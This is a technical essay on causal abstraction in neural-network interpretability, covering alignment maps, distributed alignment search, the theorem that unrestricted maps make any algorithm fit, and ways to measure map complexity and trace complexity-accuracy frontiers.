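# Limits on alignment maps in causal abstraction: complexity, downstream use and generalisation

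## What an alignment map claims, and why an unrestricted one proves nothing

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Anyone who holds the network's weights can read and alter every number it computes, but nobody starts with an account of the computation in steps a person can follow, such as comparing two items, then two others, then checking whether the results agree. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an account is true of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories, meaning explanations with no tie to the network's internal workings.

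Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an algorithm by changing an intermediate result in the algorithm, making the matching change inside the network, and comparing the outputs. If the outputs agree under every such change, the network implements the algorithm. Because an algorithm has variables and a network has layers of numbers, the test needs an alignment map to specify which changes match. The result depends heavily on how flexible the map is allowed to be.

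### An algorithm as a causal graph

For these purposes an algorithm is a small causal graph without loops. It has nodes for the input, a node for the output, and inner nodes for intermediate results, and the value of each node is a function of the nodes that point to it. With a single inner variable $v$, two functions describe the whole algorithm:

$$v = a(x), \qquad y = o(x, v).$$

The standard small example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the answer is True when both pairs match or neither does:

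$$y = \big((x_1 == x_2) == (x_3 == x_4)\big).$$

So A,A,B,B gives True, A,B,C,D gives True, and A,B,C,C gives False. For a network each letter stands for a short vector of numbers.

Several algorithms solve this task, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers three. The first computes both equalities as separate inner variables and then compares them. The second computes only the left equality as an inner variable and does everything else in the final step. The third copies the first object, $x_1$, into an inner variable and does all the comparing in the final step. All three return the right answer on every input, so we cannot tell from a network's outputs which of them, if any, it follows.

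Interventions can distinguish transferring the left equality from copying the source's whole answer. In the base input A,A,B,C, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the algorithm outputs False. The source input D,E,F,F also gives False, because its left pair does not match and its right pair does. The intervention runs the algorithm on the base but sets the left-equality variable to its value on the source, which is False. The final step then compares this False with the False from the base's right pair and outputs True. Copying the source's answer to the base would give False, so only transferring the left equality by itself gives the correct output.

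A different source, D,D,F,F, distinguishes the candidates. Its left pair matches, as the base's does, so swapping the left-equality variable leaves the output False. In the algorithm that stores the first object, the swap replaces the base's first A with D, so the left comparison becomes D against A and the output changes to True.

### Coordinates in place of neurons

A network cut at one layer also has two halves. The first half turns the input into a list of $d$ activations, $h = f(x)$, one number per neuron, and the second half turns those into an output, $y = g(h)$. The obvious way to copy an intervention is to pick a neuron for each variable and overwrite that neuron.

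*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how aligning each variable with a single neuron can fail, using a network of two hidden neurons that computes logical AND. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two results, and outputs True if the sum exceeds 1.8. The corresponding algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the first variable is replaced with its source value. Both variables are then 1, so the algorithm outputs True. In the network, the base activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activations are (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first neuron's activation gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs False and, by this test, does not implement the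 algorithm.

The error comes from choosing neurons as the units. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives activations of (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, and the network correctly answers True. The network does encode the two variables, but each is spread over both neurons.

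An alignment map generalises that rotation. It is an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses the $d$ activations as $d$ new coordinates, together with the claim that some of these coordinates, say the first $k$, hold a given variable of the algorithm. The number $k$ is the intervention size. Invertibility matters because the analyst has to get back to ordinary activations before the second half of the network can run. An interchange intervention then goes as follows:

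$$z_b = \phi(f(x_b)), \qquad z_s = \phi(f(x_s)),$$

$$z' = \big(\text{first } k \text{ coordinates of } z_s,\ \text{remaining } d-k \text{ coordinates of } z_b\big),$$

$$y_N(b, s) = g\big(\phi^{-1}(z')\big).$$

Under the same intervention, the algorithm outputs $y_A(b, s) = o(x_b, a(x_s))$. For the letters above, the map counts as correct if the network outputs True when it runs on A,A,B,C with $k$ coordinates taken from its run on D,E,F,F.

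Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which $y_N(b,s) = y_A(b,s)$. Abstraction, strictly defined, requires agreement on every pair. Real networks seldom meet this standard, and IIA measures how close they come. *Combining Causal Models* and similar work treat IIA as a direct measure of how faithful an explanation is.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, uses IIA to measure how far a candidate algorithm abstracts a network.

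### Searching for the map

Nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Before 2023 researchers tried out groups of neurons one after another. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors replaced that with distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns the map by gradient descent. The analyst fixes the layer and the intervention size, draws many pairs of base and source inputs, and computes from the algorithm what the output should be after each swap. The search then adjusts $\phi$ to minimise

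$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_N\big(y_A(b,s) \mid z'\big),$$

where $p_N$ is the probability that the network, resuming from the swapped coordinates, gives to the output the algorithm calls for. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. For hierarchical equality Sutter and colleagues drew 1.28 million interventions for training and another 10,000 for testing, and chose the inputs so that each pair of objects matched half the time, since random vectors would otherwise almost never be equal.

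In the original method, $\phi$ is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix), partly for convenience. Geiger and colleagues say that the procedure makes sense for any invertible and differentiable function, though an efficient implementation is harder.

The loss depends only on the network's final output, so it does not require the swapped coordinates to take one value when the left pair matches and another when it does not. A high score therefore shows that the coordinates carry enough information to determine the variable, but they may carry much more. Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Their algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and a rotation reached an IIA of 100%. A further rotation then split the same coordinates almost perfectly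 into a representation of the first word and a representation of the second, so the apparent representation of entailment was in fact a representation of the two words. The same check on the hierarchical equality network found no such split, which is some reason to think that network does store the left equality itself.

### A task for language models

The other recurring task is indirect object identification, or IOI, which needs a language model. A text introduces two people, one of them then gives or says something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana".

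The algorithm that Sutter and colleagues test on it has one inner variable with two values. A is the first name to appear and B is the second. If A is the giver, the names run A, B, A and the answer is B, a pattern known as ABAB. If B is the giver, the names run A, B, B and the answer is A, which gives ABBA. The variable records which pattern the input follows, and the final step uses it to read the answer from the names in the input.

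Here too, an intervention can require an output that neither run gives by itself. The base is the mango text, whose pattern is ABBA. Suppose the source is a text in which Tom and Ana appear and Tom gives something to Ana, so its pattern is ABAB. The base alone yields "Juana" and the source alone yields "Ana". After the swap puts the value ABAB into the mango text, the model should output "Kristi", because the swap should change only the pattern and keep the base's names.

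### The theorem

Nothing in the definition of an alignment map requires it to be a rotation, or to be simple in any way. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such requirement the definition is empty. Take any algorithm for a task and any network, and suppose that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs always leave different activations, at every layer.
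3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation vector makes the rest of the network return that output, with no tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variable depends on which, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Then some alignment map exists under which the algorithm abstracts the network, with perfect agreement on every interchange intervention.

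The proof is long, but the idea behind it is a lookup table. Every input produces different activations, so the activations identify the input, and the map can store in each coordinate a number that stands for the whole input. After the swap described earlier, the variable's coordinates hold the number for D,E,F,F and the remaining coordinates hold the number for A,A,B,C. No single input produces this mixture, so whoever builds the map is free to choose where the inverse map sends it. They can look up the two inputs, work out that the algorithm should output True, and send the mixture to an activation vector from which the network outputs True. The third assumption guarantees that one such vector exists. Because networks are continuous, there is a whole region of such vectors around it, enough to send every mixture to a different one and so keep the map invertible.

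The comparison of D with E takes place in the construction of the map. The network contributes a way of telling inputs apart and a way of emitting each answer, which almost any network has. The same layer will also serve a rival algorithm. For the base A,A,B,C and the source D,D,F,F, the left-equality algorithm requires False and the algorithm that copies the first object requires True. Each gets a table of its own, each table gives an IIA of 100%, and the two results together say nothing about which algorithm the network runs. (Philosophers have made much the same complaint about the claim that a physical system computes anything in particular.)

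The exceptions to these assumptions do little to weaken the result. The first assumption holds for text and for digital images. It does not hold for hierarchical equality as usually posed, because the objects are vectors from a continuous range, but any finite set of test inputs is countable and the construction works on that set. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture of most language models, satisfies the second with probability one when its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. They have no such proof for their small equality network, but in ten samples of 1.28 million inputs each they found no two inputs with the same activations. The third can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is too large for its final layer to reach every word, which seems to be rare in practice.

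The fifth assumption, unlike the others, limits what the theorem covers. When nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual answer, so a network that fails the task disagrees with the algorithm before any intervention. The high accuracies that Sutter and colleagues also report for networks that cannot do the task are therefore an experimental finding, not a consequence of the theorem. They are not very surprising, because as long as base and source differ, the swap produces a mixture, and the lookup trick works whether or not the network would have got the base right.

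### What the theorem leaves open

A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. The map in the proof relies on complete knowledge of the network and of every activation it can produce, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not establish whether gradient descent can learn such a map from limited data, or whether a learned map works on inputs outside its training data.

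In one experiment, they tried to align the equality network with the algorithm that copies the first object, using as $\phi$ a reversible network, a neural network built so that its inverse is easy to compute. When they trained the map on the full set of 1.28 million interventions, its accuracy never rose above 55%, close to chance, even on that training data. The same kind of map, fitted to only 1,000 interventions, got above 99% of them right. It seems to have had enough capacity to memorise a thousand interventions but not a million, which suggests that the size of the map and the amount of data matter a great deal in practice, whatever maps exist in principle.

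### Abstraction relative to a map class

The usual repair is to say in advance which maps are allowed. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a map class, such as all rotations or all reversible networks of a given depth. An algorithm is then a $\mathcal{V}$-abstraction of a network if

$$\exists\, \phi \in \mathcal{V} \ \text{ such that } \ y_N(b,s) = y_A(b,s) \ \text{ for all } b, s.$$

The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ reflects how networks are assumed to store information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the identity map, each variable must be stored in its own neurons. Using rotations, or the somewhat larger class of invertible linear maps, means assuming that a variable occupies a linear subspace of the activations, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Allowing all invertible functions requires no assumption. Any match available in one class is also available in every class that contains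 it, so widening the class can only add matches, both true and false.

Strict linearity blocks the lookup table, and it is easy to see how. When $\phi$ is a rotation, the activations after a swap are

$$h' = h_b + \Pi\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on base and source and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the $k$-dimensional subspace assigned to the variable. Once the analyst has chosen the subspace, the result of every swap follows from this one formula. There is nowhere to write a special answer for A,A,B,C with D,E,F,F.

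The drawback of allowing only rotations is that a network may store a variable in a way that no subspace isolates. Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer of two neurons encodes the left equality as distance from the origin, 1 for False and 2 for True, while the direction encodes something else that later layers need. Let the base be at (1, 0) and the source at (0, 2). Moving only the left equality across should give (2, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), and swapping the second gives (1, 2). Swapping along a tilted axis can't give (2, 0) either. Such a swap changes the base by the projection of (−1, 2), the difference between source and base, onto that axis. A projection never makes an obtuse angle with the original vector, but the required change, (1, 0), does. Swapping both coordinates gives (0, 2), which replaces the base's direction with the source's. In polar coordinates,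 swapping only the distance gives (2, 0). An analyst who allowed only rotations would see mediocre accuracy and might well conclude that the network does not compute the left equality. This is the same mistake as judging the AND network neuron by neuron, except that the analyst now considers rotations as well as single neurons.

It is not settled how often real networks encode variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with plainly nonlinear codes, but reports no known causal variable with a nonlinear form in a pretrained large language model. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because most searches allowed only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues raise the same concern, that a method which assumes linear storage is poorly suited to testing whether storage is linear. They advise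 deciding case by case, and keeping to linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features. Where there is no such reason, they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### Two demands on any constraint

A constraint that replaces strict linearity must reject matches in networks that do not compute the variable. Such a match is called a spurious alignment. It has high intervention accuracy but does not reflect how the network reaches its output. The easiest check is to run the same search on a control network that is known not to compute the variable, for instance because its weights are still random. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is only weak evidence that the trained network computes the variable. A harder case is a network that solves the task without computing the variable, because good performance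 does not show whether a network computes it, and we may have no independent way to know.

The constraint must also accept genuine nonlinear codes, where the network computes and uses a variable but stores it nonlinearly. Testing this needs networks whose code is known from their construction or from a separate analysis, because otherwise we can't tell whether a rejection is a mistake.

Each demand is trivial to meet alone. We could avoid spurious matches by rejecting every match, or avoid missing nonlinear codes by allowing every invertible map. Rotations do fairly well at excluding spurious matches but badly at finding nonlinear codes. They can still let spurious matches through. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can join a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs, and so pass the test with a variable the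 network does not use.

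## Choosing a class of maps and measuring its complexity

Rotations miss codes such as the polar one, while the set of all invertible functions contains a match for almost anything. An analyst who wants a class of maps between these two has to choose one and measure its complexity, so that a match with a simple map can count for more than a match with a complicated one. There is no standard way to do either. A nonlinear map can even have fewer parameters than a rotation, so it can count as simpler if complexity is measured in the obvious way, by number of parameters.

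### From single neurons to reversible networks

The weakest class contains only the identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged. The analyst still has to decide which neurons belong to which variable. Sutter and colleagues use a greedy search, which gives each variable the neuron that most reduces the loss, then adds further neurons one at a time up to a maximum intervention size. A greedy search tries 100 sets to pick eight of a layer's 16 neurons for one variable, while an exhaustive search would try 12,870. However, the greedy search can miss two neurons that reduce the loss only when chosen together.

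Rotations cover all of these choices, because reordering the neurons is itself an orthogonal map, and they add directions that cut across neurons.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues follow the rotation with a small linear step. After rotating all $d$ activations by $R$, they apply an invertible matrix $L$ to the first $i$ of the new coordinates:

$$\phi(h) = \begin{pmatrix} L & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix} R\,h.$$

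They set $i = 2$ and swap only the first coordinate. The version they train is narrower still, because its $L$ can only stretch or shrink the plane along two perpendicular axes. The class of all invertible linear maps allows any invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used maps of this kind in *Emergent Symbol-Like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*.

For nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues use reversible residual networks, or RevNets, a design from *The Reversible Residual Network* (Gomez, Ren and colleagues, 2017). The usual RevNet block splits its input into two halves and computes

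$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small ordinary networks. To go back, one subtracts $G(y_1)$ from $y_2$ to recover $x_2$, and then subtracts $F(x_2)$ from $y_1$ to recover $x_1$. Neither $F$ nor $G$ has to be invertible. The analyst controls the power of the map through the number of layers and the hidden size. For the equality network, which has 16 neurons per layer, Sutter and colleagues mainly used ten layers with a hidden size of 16. For language models they used a hidden size of 64 and between one and eight layers.

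Each linear class in this list contains the one below it, but a small RevNet class need not contain the linear classes. If $F$ and $G$ each have one hidden layer of 64 units, a block can change each half of its input only along 64 directions, which is too few to match most rotations of a thousand coordinates. A shallow RevNet built only from such blocks can therefore fit some codes that no rotation fits and still fail to fit others that a rotation fits. Putting a rotation in front of the RevNet makes the classes nested. With $F$ and $G$ set to zero, the map is then just the rotation, and each depth contains every smaller depth.

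### Swapping one coordinate under a linear map

For linear maps we can work out exactly what the extra freedom buys. Let $\phi(h) = \Phi h$ for an invertible matrix $\Phi$. Write $w$ for the first row of $\Phi$ and $u$ for the first column of $\Phi^{-1}$. Suppose the variable has one coordinate, the first. Replacing its value on the base with its value on the source gives

$$z' = \Phi h_b + \big(w \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, e_1,$$

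where $e_1$ is the vector with 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by $\Phi^{-1}$ turns $e_1$ into $u$, so

$$h' = h_b + u\,\big(w \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big), \qquad w \cdot u = 1.$$

The condition $w \cdot u = 1$ comes from the top-left entry of $\Phi\Phi^{-1} = I$. The intervention measures the difference between source and base along $w$, then moves the base by that amount along $u$, so $w$ is the direction read and $u$ is the direction written. Any two vectors with $w \cdot u = 1$ can be used. The matrix $\Phi$ then has $w$ as its first row and linearly independent vectors perpendicular to $u$ as its other rows.

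The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so the first row of a rotation and the first column of its inverse are the same unit vector. A rotation must therefore write along the direction it reads, whereas a general linear map can read one direction and write along another. Parasite features depend on this extra freedom.

In a layer of two neurons, let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0), so they differ only in the first neuron. A linear map with $w = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 3)$ sends the base to (1, 6), turning a difference of 2 in the first neuron into a change of 6 in the second. A rotation that reads along an axis at angle $\theta$ changes the second neuron by $2\sin\theta\cos\theta$, which is at most 1.

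The same formula shows that when an intervention changes only one coordinate, the rotation-plus-linear class can carry out every intervention that any invertible linear map can. Any $w$ and $u$ lie together in some plane, $R$ can rotate that plane into the first two coordinates, and a $2 \times 2$ matrix can then produce the required pair. The narrower version that Sutter and colleagues train can do the same, because stretching a plane along suitable axes can produce any angle below 90 degrees between $w$ and $u$, and $w \cdot u = 1$ requires the angle to be below 90 degrees. They describe the class as only marginally more expressive than rotations, which is true of it as a set of maps but not of the interventions it can carry out on one coordinate.

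Swapping $k$ coordinates gives $h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$, where $P$ is a projection of rank $k$. This projection is orthogonal when the map is a rotation, as in the previous section's formula for strict linearity, but may be oblique for a general linear map.

### Changes that leave the intervention as it was

Many maps that look different carry out the same intervention. Suppose we take a map $\phi$ and then apply an invertible function $A$ to the $k$ swapped coordinates and another, $B$, to the rest. Write $z^{(1)}$ for the swapped coordinates and $z^{(2)}$ for the others. After the swap, the new map has $A(z_s^{(1)})$ next to $B(z_b^{(2)})$. Running it backwards undoes $A$ and $B$ separately:

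$$\phi^{-1}\big(A^{-1}A(z_s^{(1)}),\; B^{-1}B(z_b^{(2)})\big) = \phi^{-1}\big(z_s^{(1)},\, z_b^{(2)}\big).$$

The network receives the same activations as before, so its output and the IIA are the same, however nonlinear $A$ and $B$ are. Conversely, if two maps give the same $h'$ for every possible pair of activation vectors, the swapped coordinates of one depend only on the swapped coordinates of the other, and the same is true of the unswapped coordinates.

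Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a matching result about whole abstractions. They assign each variable a block of coordinates and intervene by setting entire blocks. The changes of coordinates that preserve every abstraction built on those blocks are invertible changes inside the blocks, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, provided the analyst tracks which coordinates now belong to which variable.

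Their simplest counterexample has two binary coordinates, each holding one variable. The change of coordinates replaces the first by its XOR with the second, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Setting the original first coordinate to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the new first one, so the intervention no longer sets a fixed value. The first variable also depends on both coordinates. A change that mixes blocks can preserve a particular abstraction, as Zaghw and colleagues show with another XOR example, but every such change breaks at least one abstraction.

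The intervention can be pictured without coordinates as moving the network's activations to the point where two surfaces meet. One surface contains all activations at which the variable has its source value, and the other contains all those at which everything else is as in the base. In the polar example, these are the circle of radius 2 and the ray from the origin through the base. Labelling the circles by the logarithm of the radius changes neither the circle nor the ray. For a rotation, the surfaces are flat and perpendicular. For other linear maps they are flat but need not be perpendicular, and for nonlinear maps they may curve.

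A sound measure should therefore charge for the surfaces and not for the labels on them. Given any cost $c$ on maps, the corrected cost is

$$c^*(\phi) = \min_{A,\,B}\; c\big((A \times B) \circ \phi\big),$$

the cost of the cheapest map that carries out the same intervention. For linear classes we can count the remaining freedom exactly. A rotation has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, but only $k(d-k)$ of them affect the swap, which is the number needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace. For invertible linear maps the figures are $d^2$ and $2k(d-k)$. At width 1024, with one swapped coordinate, they come to:

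| Map class | Free parameters in the map | Parameters that affect the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 523,776 | 1,023 |
| Rotation, then any 2 × 2 linear map | 523,780 | 2,046 |
| Any invertible linear map | 1,048,576 | 2,046 |

The four extra parameters in the middle row double the freedom that matters, but the half million extra in the bottom row don't increase it. The minimum over $A$ and $B$ is much harder to find for a RevNet. Any simpler map that does the same job gives an upper bound on this minimum, but failing to find one is little evidence that none exists.

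### Intervention size as a second budget

The analyst also chooses how many coordinates to swap, although *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) presents Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that learns the number by gradient descent. Swapping more coordinates can move more information than the analyst intends, as in BERT, where the coordinates held both words rather than the entailment between them.

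Intervention size limits linear maps, because the swap can move the base only within a $k$-dimensional subspace. It does not limit an unrestricted map, because the lookup table in the proof needs only one coordinate per variable. A small intervention is therefore evidence of a simple match only if the map class is also restricted.

A larger intervention doesn't always help either. If all $d$ coordinates are swapped in from the source, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network continues from the source's activations. Suppose a network solves the task, and we test the left-equality algorithm on inputs where each pair matches half the time. The source's answer is then the required one only when the right-hand pairs of the base and source either both match or both differ, so the IIA is 50% whatever the map. If no coordinates are swapped, the base's answer is also right half the time.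 The useful sizes lie in between, and for linear maps the count $k(d-k)$ peaks at half the width. Sutter and colleagues go up to half the width on the equality network, where two variables with eight coordinates each take up all 16 neurons. It makes sense to report accuracy for several combinations of map class and intervention size, because a gain from one can look like a gain from the other.

### Counting parameters, layers and slopes

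For a language model, parameter count can oddly rank a RevNet as simpler than a rotation. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which Sutter and colleagues use for indirect object identification, has 1,024 activations per token at each layer, so a rotation of them has 523,776 free parameters. Consider a RevNet block with a hidden size of 64, in which $F$ and $G$ each have one hidden layer and act on half the width. Each has $512 \times 64 + 64 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ weights, so the block has 131,072, leaving out biases, or about a quarter of the rotation's count. Two such blocks still have fewer parameters than the rotation, four have about the same number, and eight have exactly as many weights as an unrestricted linear map.

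The order reverses on the small equality network. At width 16, a rotation has 120 free parameters, while ten blocks of hidden size 16 have 5,120 weights. The order depends on width because a rotation's parameter count grows with the square of the width, while a block's grows linearly for a fixed hidden size. At width $d$, a block with hidden size $m$ has $2dm$ weights, which is fewer than a rotation has whenever $m < (d-1)/4$.

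Subtracting the changes that have no effect on the swap corrects the parameter count only for rotations. With 64 swapped coordinates, a rotation's effective count drops to 61,440, below that of a single RevNet block. The block's weights presumably include ineffective changes too, but there is no formula for subtracting them. Parameter count is also a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear functions in general. The family $\sin(ax)$ has only one parameter, yet for any number of suitably placed points, $a$ can be chosen so that the function's sign matches any pattern of labels.

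Depth and hidden size are better measures of complexity within the RevNet family. A deeper network can copy a shallower one by setting its extra blocks to zero, and a wider hidden layer can ignore its extra units. But these measures don't determine whether two narrow layers are more complex than one wide one, or how a rotation ranks against a RevNet. They also count harmless changes as added complexity. For example, a rotation followed by an eight-layer RevNet that acts only inside the swapped coordinates has eight nonlinear layers, but it produces exactly the same interventions as the rotation alone.

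Measures based on rank or steepness describe what the map does to activations. The rank of $P$ is just the intervention size, but its norm limits how far a swap can move the base. With one coordinate, that limit is $\|u\|\,\|w\|$ times the distance between base and source. The factor $\|u\|\,\|w\|$ is 1 for a rotation and about 3.2 in the example that turned a difference of 2 into a change of 6. Rescaling a coordinate does not change this factor, and capping it gives a continuous scale from rotations to all linear maps.

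For nonlinear maps, the analogue is to limit how steep the map and its inverse can be. Measurements by Sutter and colleagues suggest why this might work. They searched for the closest pairs between 1.28 million inputs to the trained equality network and a random 10,000 of those inputs. The smallest distance between inputs that agree on both equalities was 0.085 for the raw inputs and about 0.0003 at the third layer. For inputs that differ on at least one equality, it was 0.16 for the raw inputs and 0.015 at the third layer. The second distance is therefore about 2 times the first for the raw inputs and about 45 times the first at the third layer. The network has squeezed together inputs that differ only in details irrelevant to its task, such as which object came first. A map that stores the first object must be steep to pull these inputs apart again, but a map that stores the equalities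 doesn't have to separate them.

However, I don't expect a steepness limit to allow every correct map. If a network stores a variable as small differences in its activations and amplifies them later, a map that correctly recovers the variable may also have to be steep.

### Measuring what a class can fit

Another approach measures how much arbitrary data the class can fit, regardless of the map's internals. The approach comes from work on probes, small models that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself, so high accuracy does not show that the network represents it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also train the probe on a task with random labels, and score it by how much more accurate it is on the original task. Sutter and colleagues say that *CausalGym*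 (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) already applies this method to causal abstraction.

For an alignment map, the analyst would replace each output that the algorithm requires with a random one, train the map on $n$ interventions, and find the largest $n$ at which it still gets, say, 99% right. A control-network test instead keeps the algorithm and changes the network. In the previous section, a map fitted 1,000 interventions but not 1.28 million, which hints at the possible range of this largest $n$, although the required outputs there came from an algorithm and were not random.

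This measure puts rotations and RevNets on one scale. It also passes the test of harmless changes, because it depends only on the network's outputs after a swap. But its value is specific to a particular network, layer and training procedure, and a better optimiser might fit random outputs that gradient descent fails to fit. The measure also describes a whole class, so it cannot show when the search has ended on a simple member of a powerful class.

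Description length comes closer to doing that. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and after each batch both sides retrain the same probe on everything sent so far. Adapted to alignment maps, with batches ending at interventions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the length is

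$$L = t_1 \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_N\big(y_A(b_j, s_j) \mid z'_j;\, \phi_i\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outputs and $\phi_i$ is the map trained on the first $t_i$ interventions. The first batch costs as much as guessing. After that, each required output is cheap if the current map already predicts it.

Suppose there are two possible outputs and 1.28 million interventions, so guessing throughout takes 1.28 million bits. A search that is at chance for the first 10,000 interventions, then 99% accurate with 99% confidence, has a code of about 113,000 bits. A search that reaches the same accuracy only after 500,000 interventions has a code of about 563,000 bits. The code length therefore reflects how much data each search needed, even though their final accuracy is the same. Memorisation alone does not shorten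 the code, since each batch tests the map on interventions it has not seen. A spurious map would still have a short code if it were quick to learn and worked on new interventions of the same kind.

Voita and Titov's method gives one number per search. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure complexity and accuracy separately and look for the probes that no other probe beats on both. The complexity-accuracy frontier applies the same idea to alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues cite both papers, and their plots of accuracy for RevNets of increasing depth are an informal version of the Pareto approach, with depth as the measure of complexity. They credit only the control-task method with an earlier use in causal abstraction, and they compute no description lengths. They also say that the probing literature never settled how to trade complexity against accuracy, so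 borrowing its measures does not settle the question for alignment maps.

### Restricting the maps with linguistic theory

All of these measures treat the algorithm as given and limit the map. In a 2025 workshop poster, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose basing these limits on what is known about the task. They argue that researchers should allow only maps onto subspaces consistent with established linguistic rules, and should treat each rule as a hypothesis about the network's internal causal structure.

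One of their examples is nasal assimilation, in which an "n" takes on the place of articulation of the consonant after it. The form /sen+ge/ comes out as [seŋge], with the nasal of "sing", while /sen+de/ comes out as [sende]. If a network encodes the rule, switching off the assimilation feature for /sen+ge/ should produce [senge], and switching it on for /sen+de/ should produce [seŋde]. In a Turkish example, neither intervention should change the output [kitapta].

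Predictions like these can rule out many proposed matches. No grammar of English lets the gender of a subject decide whether the verb is singular or plural, so an analyst who follows the grammar would not propose an algorithm that works this way. A proposed match can also fail by contradicting the theory's predictions about what should happen when a feature is on in the wrong place, or about which interventions should do nothing.

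A phonological rule does not specify whether a network stores a feature along a line or around a circle. The proposal to search only subspaces therefore reintroduces linearity as a separate assumption, which the linguistics neither supports nor contradicts. Without that assumption, the extra predictions only add entries to the lookup table. A sensible algorithm does not prevent spurious matches either. Nonlinear maps align even the sensible algorithm for indirect object identification with language models whose weights are random.

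Salhan and Voudouris also suggest a "localization complexity metric" for how locally a network represents a rule, but their poster gives no formula and reports no experiments. The metric's scores would depend heavily on the choice of units. If it counted neurons, it would penalise the AND network from the previous section, even though a rotation separates that network's two variables perfectly.

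## Plotting map complexity against intervention accuracy

An analyst who has chosen a measure of complexity still has to decide how much complexity to allow in the map. The analyst can put off this decision by raising the limit gradually and reporting the best intervention accuracy found at each level. The resulting curve is called the complexity-accuracy frontier. The hope is that a network that computes a variable will match the algorithm under simpler maps than a network that does not.

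### Drawing the curve

The analyst first fixes the algorithm, the layer and the intervention size, because each of these affects accuracy by itself. Next comes a ladder of map classes in order of complexity. For a language model, the ladder might start with rotations and go on to a rotation followed by a RevNet of one, two, four and eight layers. For each class, the analyst trains several maps from different random starting points and scores them on pairs of base and source inputs that played no part in training. If $\phi_{j,r}$ is the map from class $j$ and starting point $r$, and $c_j$ is the complexity of the class, the frontier is

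$$F(c) = \max_{j:\ c_j \le c}\ \max_{r}\ \mathrm{IIA}(\phi_{j,r}).$$

Picking the best starting point by its test score would inflate the result slightly, so the map should be chosen using a separate validation set. On the equality network, Sutter and colleagues set aside as many interventions for validation as for testing. With 10,000 test interventions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a difference of five percentage points between two starting points almost certainly comes from the search rather than the choice of test pairs.

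The analyst then drops every result that a simpler map equals or beats, and repeats the procedure on a control network. These invented figures show what might come out:

| Map | Trained network | Control network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 62% | 50% |
| Rotation + 1-layer RevNet | 75% | 55% |
| Rotation + 2-layer RevNet | 71% | 61% |
| Rotation + 4-layer RevNet | 94% | 78% |
| Rotation + 8-layer RevNet | 97% | 96% |

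The two-layer result on the trained network drops out because a one-layer map does better. The two-layer class contains the one-layer class, so its best map cannot be worse on the data used to fit it. The drop of four points on new pairs therefore most likely means that gradient descent got stuck.

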